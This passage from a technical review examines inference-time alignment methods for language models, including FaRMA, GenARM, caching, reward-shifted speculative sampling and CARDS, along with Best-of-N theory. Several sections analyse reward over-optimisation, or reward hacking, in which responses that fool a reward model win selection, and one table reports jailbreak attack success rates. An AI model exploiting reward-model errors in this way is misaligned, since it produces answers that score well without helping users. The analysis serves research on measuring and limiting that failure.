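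A 128-token response then takes 128 reward calls, however many candidates the software considers at each step. With an ordinary reward model and 40 candidates per step, it would take 5,120.

Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses. The other compares the score of a prefix with the score of its best one-token extension:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[V(x, y_{\leq t}) - \max_{v} V(x, y_{\leq t}, v)\Big]^2$$

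If this loss is zero for every prefix, each prefix has the same score as the best response that can follow from it. FaRMA needs one pass to find the maximum, whereas an ordinary reward model would need one pass per vocabulary token.

Rashid and colleagues argue that this is a better score than the value function in Controlled Decoding. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 equally often, and another always leads to 4. The value function scores them 0 and 4, although only the first can lead to the best response. FaRMA would score them 6 and 4. The exact prefix score at β = 0.7 is also higher for the first, at 5.5 against 4.

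But the maximum doesn't depend on how likely the base model is to write the best completion. If only one completion in 10,000 earned 6 and the rest earned 0, FaRMA would still score the prefix at 6, while the exact score would be 0.3. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary also tends to select tokens whose scores are overestimated.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for summaries and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for dialogue. The table gives the average reward from a separate reward model, followed by the total generation time for 100 summaries or 50 dialogue responses:

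| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.98 / 2 min | 1.18 / 2 min |
| ARGS | 1.46 / 32 min | 1.41 / 26 min |
| PARGS | 1.56 / 31 min | 1.63 / 31 min |
| CARDS | 1.73 / 17 min | 1.92 / 20 min |
| FaRMA | 2.05 / 5 min | 1.80 / 5 min |
| DPO | 2.08 / 2 min | 1.73 / 2 min |

FaRMA was about five to six times as fast as ARGS. It took about 2.5 times as long as generation without steering, which is close to what two equally large models running in turn should take. FaRMA's reward was higher than PARGS's by about two standard errors on summaries and less than one on dialogue.

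CARDS took three to four times as long as FaRMA because it made more base-model calls (305 per summary, compared with 53), even though it made fewer reward calls (33, compared with 53). That was with a low target reward, set to the average that the DPO-trained model achieved. With a target of 4.25, CARDS reached a reward of 2.16 on summaries and 2.81 on dialogue, but took 45 minutes on summaries and 50 on dialogue.

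The comparison leaves out Best-of-N because CARDS had outperformed it in earlier work. This omission is significant because Best-of-10 did well in the same group's 2024 tests.

### GenARM: rewards as log-probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, also use a language model as the reward model, but they keep its outputs as probabilities. The reward for a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

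$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training on preference pairs makes preferred responses more probable under $\pi_r$ than rejected ones. Substituting this reward into the target distribution gives a product with one factor per token, which suggests a simple rule for the next token v:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

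The software adds the two models' log probabilities for each token. Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reward model gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. At β = 1, the combined probabilities are 46%, 35% and 19%. As with FaRMA, generating each token takes one pass through each model.

This design makes prefix scores less arbitrary. Because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, fixing the reward gaps between complete responses also fixes the probability of every prefix. But the next-token rule still only approximates the target distribution. Suppose both models start a two-token response with A or B equally often. After A, both are certain of the second token, and after B, both split evenly between two tokens. At β = 1, the rule starts with A half the time, while the target distribution starts with A two thirds of the time, because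 the response starting with A has a higher reward than either response starting with B.

GenARM can steer a large base model with a smaller reward model, and it can combine several preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with adjustable weights. But each preference needs its own reward model, so with three preferences each token takes four passes, one through the base model and three through the reward models. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate reward models with one that takes the desired weights into account. *UniARM* (2026) also uses a single model for several preferences.

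Other successors change how the guidance works. GenARM gives the reward model the same weight at every token, while *TARo* (2026) uses a reward model trained for reasoning and trains a small router to choose its weight at each token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) trains a token-level value model from whole-response rewards. Earlier methods trained the prediction at every token to match the final reward, but this one requires only the combined prediction to match it. The values can then differ between tokens, but many sets of values have the same total, so the loss alone doesn't determine which tokens deserve the credit.

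### Reading the prefix only once

Caching can reduce the compute each call needs without a new kind of reward model. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, apply it to a method that generates several candidates for each step, scores them and keeps the best. Many implementations of this kind of search append the chosen text to the prompt after each step and have the base model process the whole text again. Shen and colleagues instead keep the base model's cache. Each candidate starts from a copy of it, and the next step starts from the best candidate's cache.

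Let |x| be the prompt length, T the response length, N the number of steps and K the number of candidates per step. Without the cache, the base model reads the prompt and up to T response tokens for each of the KN candidates. With the cache, it reads the prompt once and processes only the new tokens. Each step adds about T/N tokens per candidate, so N steps with K candidates add KT in total:

$$\text{without cache: } K(|x|N + NT) \qquad\qquad \text{with cache: } |x| + KT$$

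For a 100-token prompt and a 512-token response written in eight steps, with five candidates per step, the formula gives an upper limit of 5 × (800 + 4,096) = 24,480 tokens without the cache. Using the actual lengths gives 15,520, because early candidates have little text before them. With the cache, the total is 100 + 5 × 512 = 2,660, about a sixth of 15,520.

These totals cover only the base model. The published algorithm doesn't keep a cache for the reward model, which scores every candidate. If the reward model is as large as the base model and reads each text in full, it processes another 15,520 tokens. Caching in the base model alone reduces the combined total from 31,040 tokens to 18,180, while caching in both models would reduce it to 5,320. Caching in the reward model requires a one-directional model, as in RAD.

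On 50 mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and five candidates per step, the cache cut the time from 165.4 to 39.1 seconds. Rereading the prefix once per candidate probably doesn't explain a saving this large. At about seven steps per solution, the cache saved 3.5 seconds per candidate, enough time for the same model to write more than 200 tokens. The version without the cache may have reread the text for every new token.

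Keeping the cache also improved the responses in one test. Without any reward guidance, a Llama model's helpfulness score on UltraFeedback was 0.580 when it wrote each response in one go, 0.575 when it wrote in steps with the cache, and 0.469 when it reread the text after each step. Accuracy on mathematics was nearly the same with the cache as with rereading. Shen and colleagues suggest that helpfulness may drop because rereading splits the text into different tokens, especially around spaces, or puts special markers in the wrong place. If so, passing on the original tokens would also prevent the drop.

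Scoring less often also saves reward calls. In the mathematics tests, scoring every 64 tokens gave 73.0% accuracy with 9.3 steps per solution, while scoring every 128 tokens gave 77.2% with 4.9 steps. Scoring at natural breaks in the reasoning gave the highest accuracy, 79.9%, with 7.2 steps. Skipping scores at random is less promising, since picking a random candidate half the time removed about half of the gain in accuracy.

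### Replacing the reward model with a draft model

Speculative sampling was designed to speed up ordinary generation. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and a large model checks them all in one pass. In this literature, the large model is called the target model, but here it is the base model. The software accepts each drafted token v with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{draft}}(v)}\right)$$

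At the first rejected token, speculative decoding discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a residual distribution proportional to $\max(0, \pi_{\text{base}} - \pi_{\text{draft}})$. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) notes that the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own text.

Training the draft model on preferences would therefore leave the output unchanged and make the check fail more often. In one test, the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 8%.

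In their August 2025 paper on reward-shifted speculative sampling, Li and colleagues change the check so that the preferences remain. They use two versions of the draft model. The first, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, learns to imitate preferred responses, and the second, $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$, gets further training with DPO. The DPO version writes the draft, and the software accepts token v with probability

$$P(\text{accept } v) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v)}\right)$$

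After a rejection, it draws a replacement from

$$\pi_{\text{residual}}(v) \;\propto\; \max\left(0,\; \pi_{\text{DPO}}(v)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v)} - 1\right)\right)$$

The argument that this recovers the target distribution π* assumes an ideally aligned draft model, with $\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \pi_{\text{SFT}}\exp(r/\beta)$. It has three steps:

1. Multiplying $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ by $\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ gives $\pi_{\text{base}}\exp(r/\beta)$, which is π*. The ratio in the acceptance rule therefore equals $\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{DPO}}$.
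2. The chance of drafting and accepting a token is then $\min(\pi_{\text{DPO}}, \pi^{*})$.
3. Replacements add $\max(0, \pi^{*} - \pi_{\text{DPO}})$, which brings the total to π*.

The proof leaves out the constants that make each set of probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and exp(r/β) is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The SFT draft model gives them 80% and 20%, so the ideal DPO version gives them 50% each. The base model also gives them 50% each, so the target is 20% and 80%. The software always accepts the second token but accepts the first with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When it rejects the first token, it substitutes the second. The output is therefore 31% and 69%, about two thirds of the way from the base model to the target.

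The software can easily fix this for a single token by summing $\pi_{\text{DPO}}\,\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ over the vocabulary and dividing the ratio by the sum, which is 1.56 in the example. A second problem would remain, because the assumption is about complete responses and the check works on single tokens. The draft models' token probabilities depend on how a small model would finish the response, and the base model may finish it differently.

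### Results of reward-shifted speculative sampling

Li and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, with draft models of 0.125 to 0.5 billion parameters. Each cell gives the gold reward and the seconds per response. Best-of-N used ten drafts for Llama and five for the OPT models:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | OPT 6.7B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.63 / 6.5 | 3.21 / 5.5 | 3.13 / 9.5 |
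| Standard speculative sampling | 5.74 / 7.6 | 2.00 / 3.1 | 3.85 / 14.9 |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 6.14 / 10.7 | 3.88 / 7.8 | 4.06 / 13.6 |
| Best-of-N | 6.37 / 58.0 | 3.28 / 22.7 | 3.49 / 69.4 |

The new method was 5.4 times as fast as Best-of-10 on Llama, but its reward was lower. On OPT 13B, it was 5.1 times as fast as Best-of-5 and had a higher reward. It was also faster than CARDS on all three models.

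The speedups depend on slow baselines, because Best-of-N apparently generated its drafts one after another. With the more plausible time of 47 seconds for Best-of-5 on OPT 13B, the speedup would be 3.5 times instead of 5.1 times. Generating ten Llama drafts in one batch might take about as long as the new method, though it would use far more computation.

The new method is slower than ordinary generation on all three models, even though it makes fewer base-model calls. On Llama, it made 86 calls instead of 128 and took 10.7 seconds. At the usual speed, 86 calls would take about 4.4 seconds, so the small draft models and other overhead probably account for more than half of the time.

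The rewards are also hard to interpret. Standard speculative sampling should score the same as the unsteered model, but it scored 1.21 points lower on OPT 6.7B and 0.72 points higher on OPT 13B. The new method beat the unsteered model by 0.51 to 0.93 points, and on OPT 13B it beat standard speculative sampling by only 0.21 points. These are single runs, so much of the gain could be noise or a software fault.

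The draft models don't seem to be ideally aligned either. DPO training lowered the gold reward of both OPT draft models, from 3.55 to 3.18 and from 3.59 to 3.45. The draft model for Llama ranked the preferred response higher in only 43% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check and sensitive to training. They also tried raising $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ in the residual distribution to a power γ. The theory requires γ = 1, but on OPT 13B the best value was below 0.5.

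As further evidence that the method approaches the target distribution, the paper compares the method's reward of 6.14 on Llama with 4.85 for a Llama model trained with DPO and 5.62 for one trained with PPO. But the unsteered model scored 5.63, so neither trained model had improved on this measure, and beating them is weak evidence that the method comes close to the target.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (September 2026) applies a related idea to flow models, which generate an output by gradually transforming random noise. It uses the difference between a small model before and after preference training as a reward to steer a much larger model. This method also needs no separate reward model, but the paper doesn't show whether it works for text.

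### What each approach gives up

An ordinary reward model is easy to replace, because it needs only text as input and can come from anyone. Most of the faster methods lose this advantage:

| Method | Can use an existing reward model | Needs the base model's vocabulary | Training for a new preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaRMA | no | yes | a new reward model |
| GenARM | no | yes | a new reward model |
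| Caching | yes, but a reward-model cache needs a one-directional model | no | none if a reward model exists |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | no | yes | a new draft model |

The vocabulary matters because three of these methods combine two models' numbers for the same token. This limits the choice of draft models, and Li and colleagues chose their model pairs partly for this reason. Changing the base model can also require new training. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* points out that fine-tuning the large model makes an existing draft model a poorer match. More drafted tokens then fail the check, and generation slows down.

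Training for FaRMA can take more GPU time than aligning the base model directly. For summaries, FaRMA took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 4.7 GPU-hours. DPO took 2.5 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU, training only a small set of added weights. The DPO-trained model generated responses in less than half the time FaRMA needed, with about the same reward. FaRMA therefore makes most sense when an operator can't train the base model, or wants to steer one base model towards several preferences.

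Avoiding training while keeping the choice of reward model requires scoring complete responses again. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the vectors that enter the base model's output layer. The base model writes a batch of complete responses, and the reward model scores them. The method then shifts the noise in the directions that led to high rewards and repeats the process. It reached higher rewards than Best-of-N with the same number of responses. It also did better than RE-Control, an earlier method that steers the same vectors with a value function trained on data collected from 349,000 prompts.

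## Are the faster responses as well aligned?

In Li and colleagues' tests, CARDS produced better-rated responses than Best-of-20 and the other slower methods. Its lead was large on the reward model that had guided generation but much smaller on other measures. A high score from that model doesn't prove that an answer is good, and selecting more strongly for an imperfect score can eventually make answers worse.

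### Reward scores and judges' ratings

Li and colleagues scored finished responses to HH-RLHF prompts with the reward model that had steered generation. They also had GPT-4 and Claude 3 rate each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, harmlessness and detail. In the table, PPO is a version of the base model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Method | Steering reward | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
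|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No steering | 5.80 | 5.26 | 6.49 |
| | PPO | 6.10 | 5.76 | 6.81 |
| | Best-of-20 | 7.65 | 5.80 | 6.55 |
| | ARGS | 7.85 | 5.82 | 6.68 |
| | TreeBoN | 7.89 | 6.05 | 6.98 |
| | CARDS | 8.30 | 6.28 | 7.14 |
| Mistral 7B | No steering | 5.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| | PPO | 6.59 | 7.38 | 7.83 |
| | Best-of-20 | 7.61 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| | ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 | 7.92 |
| | TreeBoN | 9.46 | 7.58 | 7.96 |
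| | CARDS | 12.49 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

CARDS ranks first in every column. On Mistral, though, it raised the steering reward by 7.44 points, GPT-4's rating by 0.60 and Claude 3's by only 0.16. If every pair of responses had a reward gap of 7.44, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people prefer the steered response 99.9% of the time. When GPT-4 compared the responses directly, CARDS won or tied 86% of the time.

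The paper has no error bars, but a repeat of the CARDS run on Mistral gives some idea of the noise. GPT-4's rating differed by 0.01 between the two runs and Claude 3's by 0.07. Claude 3 rated CARDS above the unsteered model by only about twice that 0.07 difference.

Some reward models give high scores to repetitive text, but repetition doesn't seem to explain CARDS's high scores. Diversity, which falls when a response repeats itself, rose from 0.704 to 0.742 on LLaMA and from 0.834 to 0.846 on Mistral. Coherence, which measures how closely a response relates to its prompt, fell slightly on LLaMA (0.872 to 0.856) and rose on Mistral (0.853 to 0.874).

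### What does a win-or-tie rate hide?

GPT-4 and Claude 3 also compared CARDS's responses pairwise with those of other methods. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that CARDS won or tied, averaged over the two judges. RAIN is a tree-search method in which the language model evaluates its own unfinished text.

| Opponent | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.5% | 82.5% |
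| PPO | 62.0% | 75.5% |
| DPO | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| ARGS | 71.5% | 98.5% |
| RAIN | 90.5% | 93.0% |

The paper's abstract claims "over 90% win-ties", which is true of four of these ten averages.

The paper combines wins and ties into one rate and gives no separate figure for wins. Ties are probably common, because the judges give each response a score out of 10. Against PPO on LLaMA, CARDS won or tied 62% of the comparisons and lost 38%. If it won 38% and tied 24%, the two methods were equally good, and PPO's win-or-tie rate would also be 62%. If CARDS won fewer than 38%, PPO was better.

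The pairwise results also conflict with the ratings. On Mistral, GPT-4 rated ARGS above the unsteered model (7.57 against 7.05). Yet CARDS won or tied 98.5% of comparisons with ARGS and only 82.5% with the unsteered model, which suggests that ARGS's responses were worse than the unsteered model's.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, CARDS raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers from 0.77% to 1.61% on LLaMA and from 5.88% to 6.77% on Mistral. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 6% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, which is about the size of the gain on Mistral.

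All these models stopped after 128 tokens, or about 95 English words. The judges were told not to mark a response down for being cut off, so the ratings often cover only the opening of an answer. They don't show whether a long explanation stays consistent or a long calculation reaches the right result. They also can't show some known effects of optimising too hard for reward. For example, Lambert lists verbose, confident answers that score well without helping more, but a 128-token cap leaves little room for verbosity.

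### Safety

For safety, Li and colleagues used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack success rate is the share of these requests for which the model gives a harmful response:

| Base model | Method | AdvBench | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No steering | 100% | 96% |
| | Best-of-20 | 95% | 93% |
| | CARDS | 93% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | No steering | 71% | 85% |
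| | Best-of-20 | 67% | 88% |
| | CARDS | 63% | 82% |

CARDS did better than Best-of-20 in all four cases, but neither method made LLaMA safe. One likely reason is that unsteered LLaMA almost never refused, which left few refusals to select. The three-point improvement for Mistral on SafeRLHF is six prompts out of 200 and could easily be chance. GPT-4o also gave a safety score from 1 to 5. The average score rose in three of the four cases and fell in the other, but the paper doesn't say which end of the scale is safer.

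### A second reward model and other prompts

Li and colleagues also scored each base model's responses with the reward model that belonged to the other one. This is a fairer test, because the second reward model had no part in choosing the text:

| Method | LLaMA responses, Mistral reward model | Mistral responses, LLaMA reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.58 | 6.05 |
| PPO | 3.67 | 6.00 |
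| DPO | 1.82 | 6.05 |
| ARGS | 2.94 | 2.05 |
| RAIN | 4.50 | 5.27 |
| CARDS | 3.89 | 6.14 |

On LLaMA, CARDS keeps most of its gain when a different reward model scores the responses. It scores 2.31 points above the unsteered model, compared with 2.50 on its own reward model, although the two scales may differ. RAIN scores higher than CARDS, at 4.50 against 3.89. RAIN uses no external reward model, so it could not have exploited the errors of either one.

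On Mistral, a gain of 7.44 points under the steering reward model shrinks to 0.09 under the second reward model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 0.09 corresponds to a 52% chance that people prefer the steered response. The second model scores ARGS four points below the unsteered model, even though ARGS's own reward model scored it almost four points above. Either reward model could be wrong, but they disagree so much that the steering reward can't be used as evidence of quality. In the August 2025 comparison, which used a separate "gold" reward model, CARDS matched Best-of-10 on Llama 3 but scored below Best-of-5 on both OPT models.

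CARDS's ratings don't depend on one particular reward model. When Li and colleagues steered Mistral with a different one, GPT-4 rated the responses 7.80 and Claude 3 8.01, about the same as before.

They also ran the Mistral setup on UltraFeedback prompts to test it on unfamiliar requests. The average reward fell from 12.17 to 10.63, GPT-4's rating from 7.66 to 7.30 and Claude 3's from 8.12 to 7.85. They consider this robust, but the test has no unsteered responses for comparison, so it doesn't show whether steering helped on these prompts. The tests on BeaverTails and HelpSteer compare CARDS with ARGS, but only on the reward used for steering. CARDS scored 0.25 points higher on BeaverTails and 0.96 points higher on HelpSteer.

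### Why can a higher score mean a worse answer?

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, happens when selection for a higher score starts to lower true quality. In a classic 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models to imitate a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the imitations' scores kept rising. They found this with both Best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

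Suppose the base model writes weak answers 70% of the time, good answers 29% of the time and answers that trick the reward model 1% of the time. These tricks are no better than weak answers, but they score 2, while good answers score 1 and weak ones score 0. Best-of-N returns a good answer if the N drafts include at least one good answer and no tricks, which has a probability of $0.99^N - 0.70^N$.

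| N | Average score | Good answer | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 29% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 72% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 88% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.18 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% | 63% |

The score rises all the way, but quality peaks at about ten drafts. An operator who watched only the score would keep raising N.

An imperfect score doesn't always cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every response. This score still ranks responses correctly, so it never harms Best-of-N. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

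*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the reward model is among the best responses, and that averages over all responses don't measure this. In the example, confusing one weak answer with another would do no harm, but the 1% of tricks do harm because they are at the top of the ranking.

### When is Best-of-N optimal?

Sriraman and Block (March 2026) work out how accurate the reward model must be for Best-of-N. They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a single draft from the base model, with ties counted as half. The reward model's error, ε, is the probability that it ranks two drafts from the base model in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if the reward model scores the drafts equally but one is truly better, or if they are equally good but the reward model prefers one. In the example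 above, ε is only 1.3%.

The third quantity is how far the base model is from the performance that the operator wants. Let π* now be any better distribution over responses that serves as the standard of comparison. For a number M, define

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^{*} \| \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \max\big(0,\; \pi^{*}(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$$

This is the share of π*'s probability that can't be matched if no response can become more than M times as likely as under the base model. For example, if π* gives a response 50% and the base model gives it 1%, then M = 20 allows at most 20%, which is 30 percentage points short, while M = 50 allows the full 50%.

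Up to a constant factor, the win rate of Best-of-N falls short of the win rate of π* by at most

$$N\,\varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^{*} \| \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the damage from scoring errors. It grows with N because Best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely, including one that the reward model scores too highly. The second term is the loss from drawing too few responses, which shrinks as N grows. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that only draws responses and reads their scores can improve on the guarantee of Best-of-N with the right N by more than a logarithmic factor.

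The result doesn't give the right N in practice, because ε and π* are unknown and the constant is unspecified. It also depends on judging responses by win rate. A 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues used the average true reward instead and assumed a small squared error in the scores. Under those conditions Best-of-N is not optimal, and a more complicated version with a penalty does better. Sriraman and Block reply that people usually supply only comparisons, so the numerical value of a "true reward" means little. This is reasonable for chat, but a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss. Sriraman and Block also show in an appendix that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward.

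Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as N rises. It generates N drafts and picks one at random from the top N/M, where M stays fixed. With M = 10 in the example, the top tenth of a large pool contains nine good answers for every trick, so the chance of a good answer settles at 90%, whereas Best-of-1,000 would almost always return a trick. The operator still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

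Other recent theory supports Best-of-N as a strong baseline. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest average reward any method can reach for a given divergence from the base model. For the target distribution, the gain in average reward is β times the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between it and the base model. Best-of-N came close to the limit in the paper's experiments. But this limit concerns the reward that the method optimises. The paper also proves that a larger reward error and a smaller β take the result further from the ideal, and shows that averaging several reward models reduces this problem. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports that adjusting the weight given to each reward model in such a group reduced reward hacking on mathematics and questions about images.

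*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that one score can express people's preferences. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking can represent. The method estimates a preference for each pair among the N drafts, then picks a draft at random, with probabilities set to maximize its estimated chance of being preferred to the strongest alternative. Its worst-case loss is proportional to the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of how well the base model covers good responses, and the paper proves that this is essentially the best possible.

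All this theory assumes that a reward or preference model is already available. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study when people's judgements are enough to learn one. They assume that each response is either good or bad, and that the rule deciding which belongs to a known class of rules. If the base model writes a good response with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) log(1/δ) drafts include a good one with probability at least 1 − δ. For γ = 10% and δ = 1%, that is 47 drafts. The harder part is recognising the good draft. Learning is possible exactly when the class has a finite "alignment dimension", which is the largest number of response pairs such that, for every possible pattern of winners, some rule in the class produces that pattern. The proof uses an algorithm that learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament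 among the drafts.

### Measuring the true gain

An operator can't identify the best N from the score, so they have to measure quality separately. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues show how to do this from ordinary responses. They stored 512 responses from each of three small language models to 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the score of the selected response kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

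Their October 2026 method needs one response per prompt with a known outcome, such as whether the answer was correct, and a pool of further responses without outcomes. The pool shows how the first response ranks. If a share F of the base model's responses score no higher and ties are negligible, Best-of-N makes that response

$$w = N F^{\,N-1}$$

times as likely. At N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median only 0.06 times. A second model predicts the quality of the Best-of-N choice, and the method corrects this prediction by adding w times the error in the prediction for the known response. The average is then right even if the predictions are wrong.

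In a synthetic test at N = 256, predictions alone missed the true value by 0.369 on average, while the corrected estimate missed it by 0.003. But the corrected estimate's 95% confidence interval was 0.455 wide, compared with 0.052 at N = 8, because a few highly ranked responses receive nearly all the weight in the estimate.

Schweisthal and colleagues therefore add a cautious rule. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement for each candidate N, picks the N with the highest bound, and uses a single draft if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance of doing worse than the base model is at most a level the operator sets. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated improvement, while always using N = 256 was often harmful.

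Open-ended requests would need human ratings instead of correct answers. The formula for w also depends on how Best-of-N ranks complete responses, so it doesn't apply to CARDS.

### What follows for segment-level methods?

Segment-level methods apply the reward model many times to one response, so they can select for high reward much more strongly than one would expect from the number of tokens they generate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simple case in which the reward is a sum over independent symbols. If each symbol is good half the time, choosing the best of four candidates for each symbol makes 94% of the chosen symbols good, however long the sequence is.

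The same efficiency should apply to the reward model's errors, although this is an inference from the theory, which covers neither CARDS nor dependent segments. Best-of-20 can make a response at most 20 times as likely as it is under the base model. In CARDS, the limit for each segment is the average number of candidates needed to get one accepted, and these limits multiply along the response. On LLaMA, CARDS generated about 6.5 candidates for each of roughly six segments, so a response could become at most around 75,000 times as likely. Few responses would come near that limit, but an error that the reward model makes in every segment could become far more likely than under Best-of-20. Suppose each of seven segments has a 1% chance of containing a trick that the reward model scores highest. An unsteered response would contain at least one such trick 7% of the time. Choosing the best of ten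 candidates for every segment would raise this to 51%.

CARDS selects less aggressively than that because it treats all candidates above its threshold alike. But errors in scoring prefixes could add to the problem, and they have more chances to affect a longer response.

The 45 combinations of β and target reward that Li and colleagues tried can't show whether quality peaks, because they measured only the steering reward. Their other experiments on Mistral are more useful:

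| Mistral 7B setup | Steering reward | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| CARDS, batch of 4 | 9.74 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| CARDS, batch of 2 | 10.78 | 7.41 | 8.01 |
| CARDS, main experiment | 12.49 | 7.65 | 8.05 |
| CARDS, segments end at full stops | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 |

Higher rewards mostly go with higher ratings here, and neither judge's ratings peak and then fall as rewards rise. This suggests that CARDS had not reached the point where stronger selection lowers ratings for short answers to these prompts. The evidence is indirect because the setups differ in more than the strength of selection.

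However, decoding-time methods can pass that point. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found reward hacking in their tests of such methods and reduced it by limiting the reward to a fixed range.

They also prove that, within such a range, the best reward to steer with has two levels. Responses above a threshold get the maximum, B, and those below it get zero. Steering then multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most exp(B/β), which is about 20 when B = 3 and β = 1. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the average quality the steered model achieves, whereas CARDS aims for the same final reward on every prompt. Finding the threshold requires sampling complete responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues consider this a small overhead, but it could be large for CARDS, because 20 responses of 128 tokens contain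 three times as many tokens as CARDS generated to produce an answer on LLaMA.
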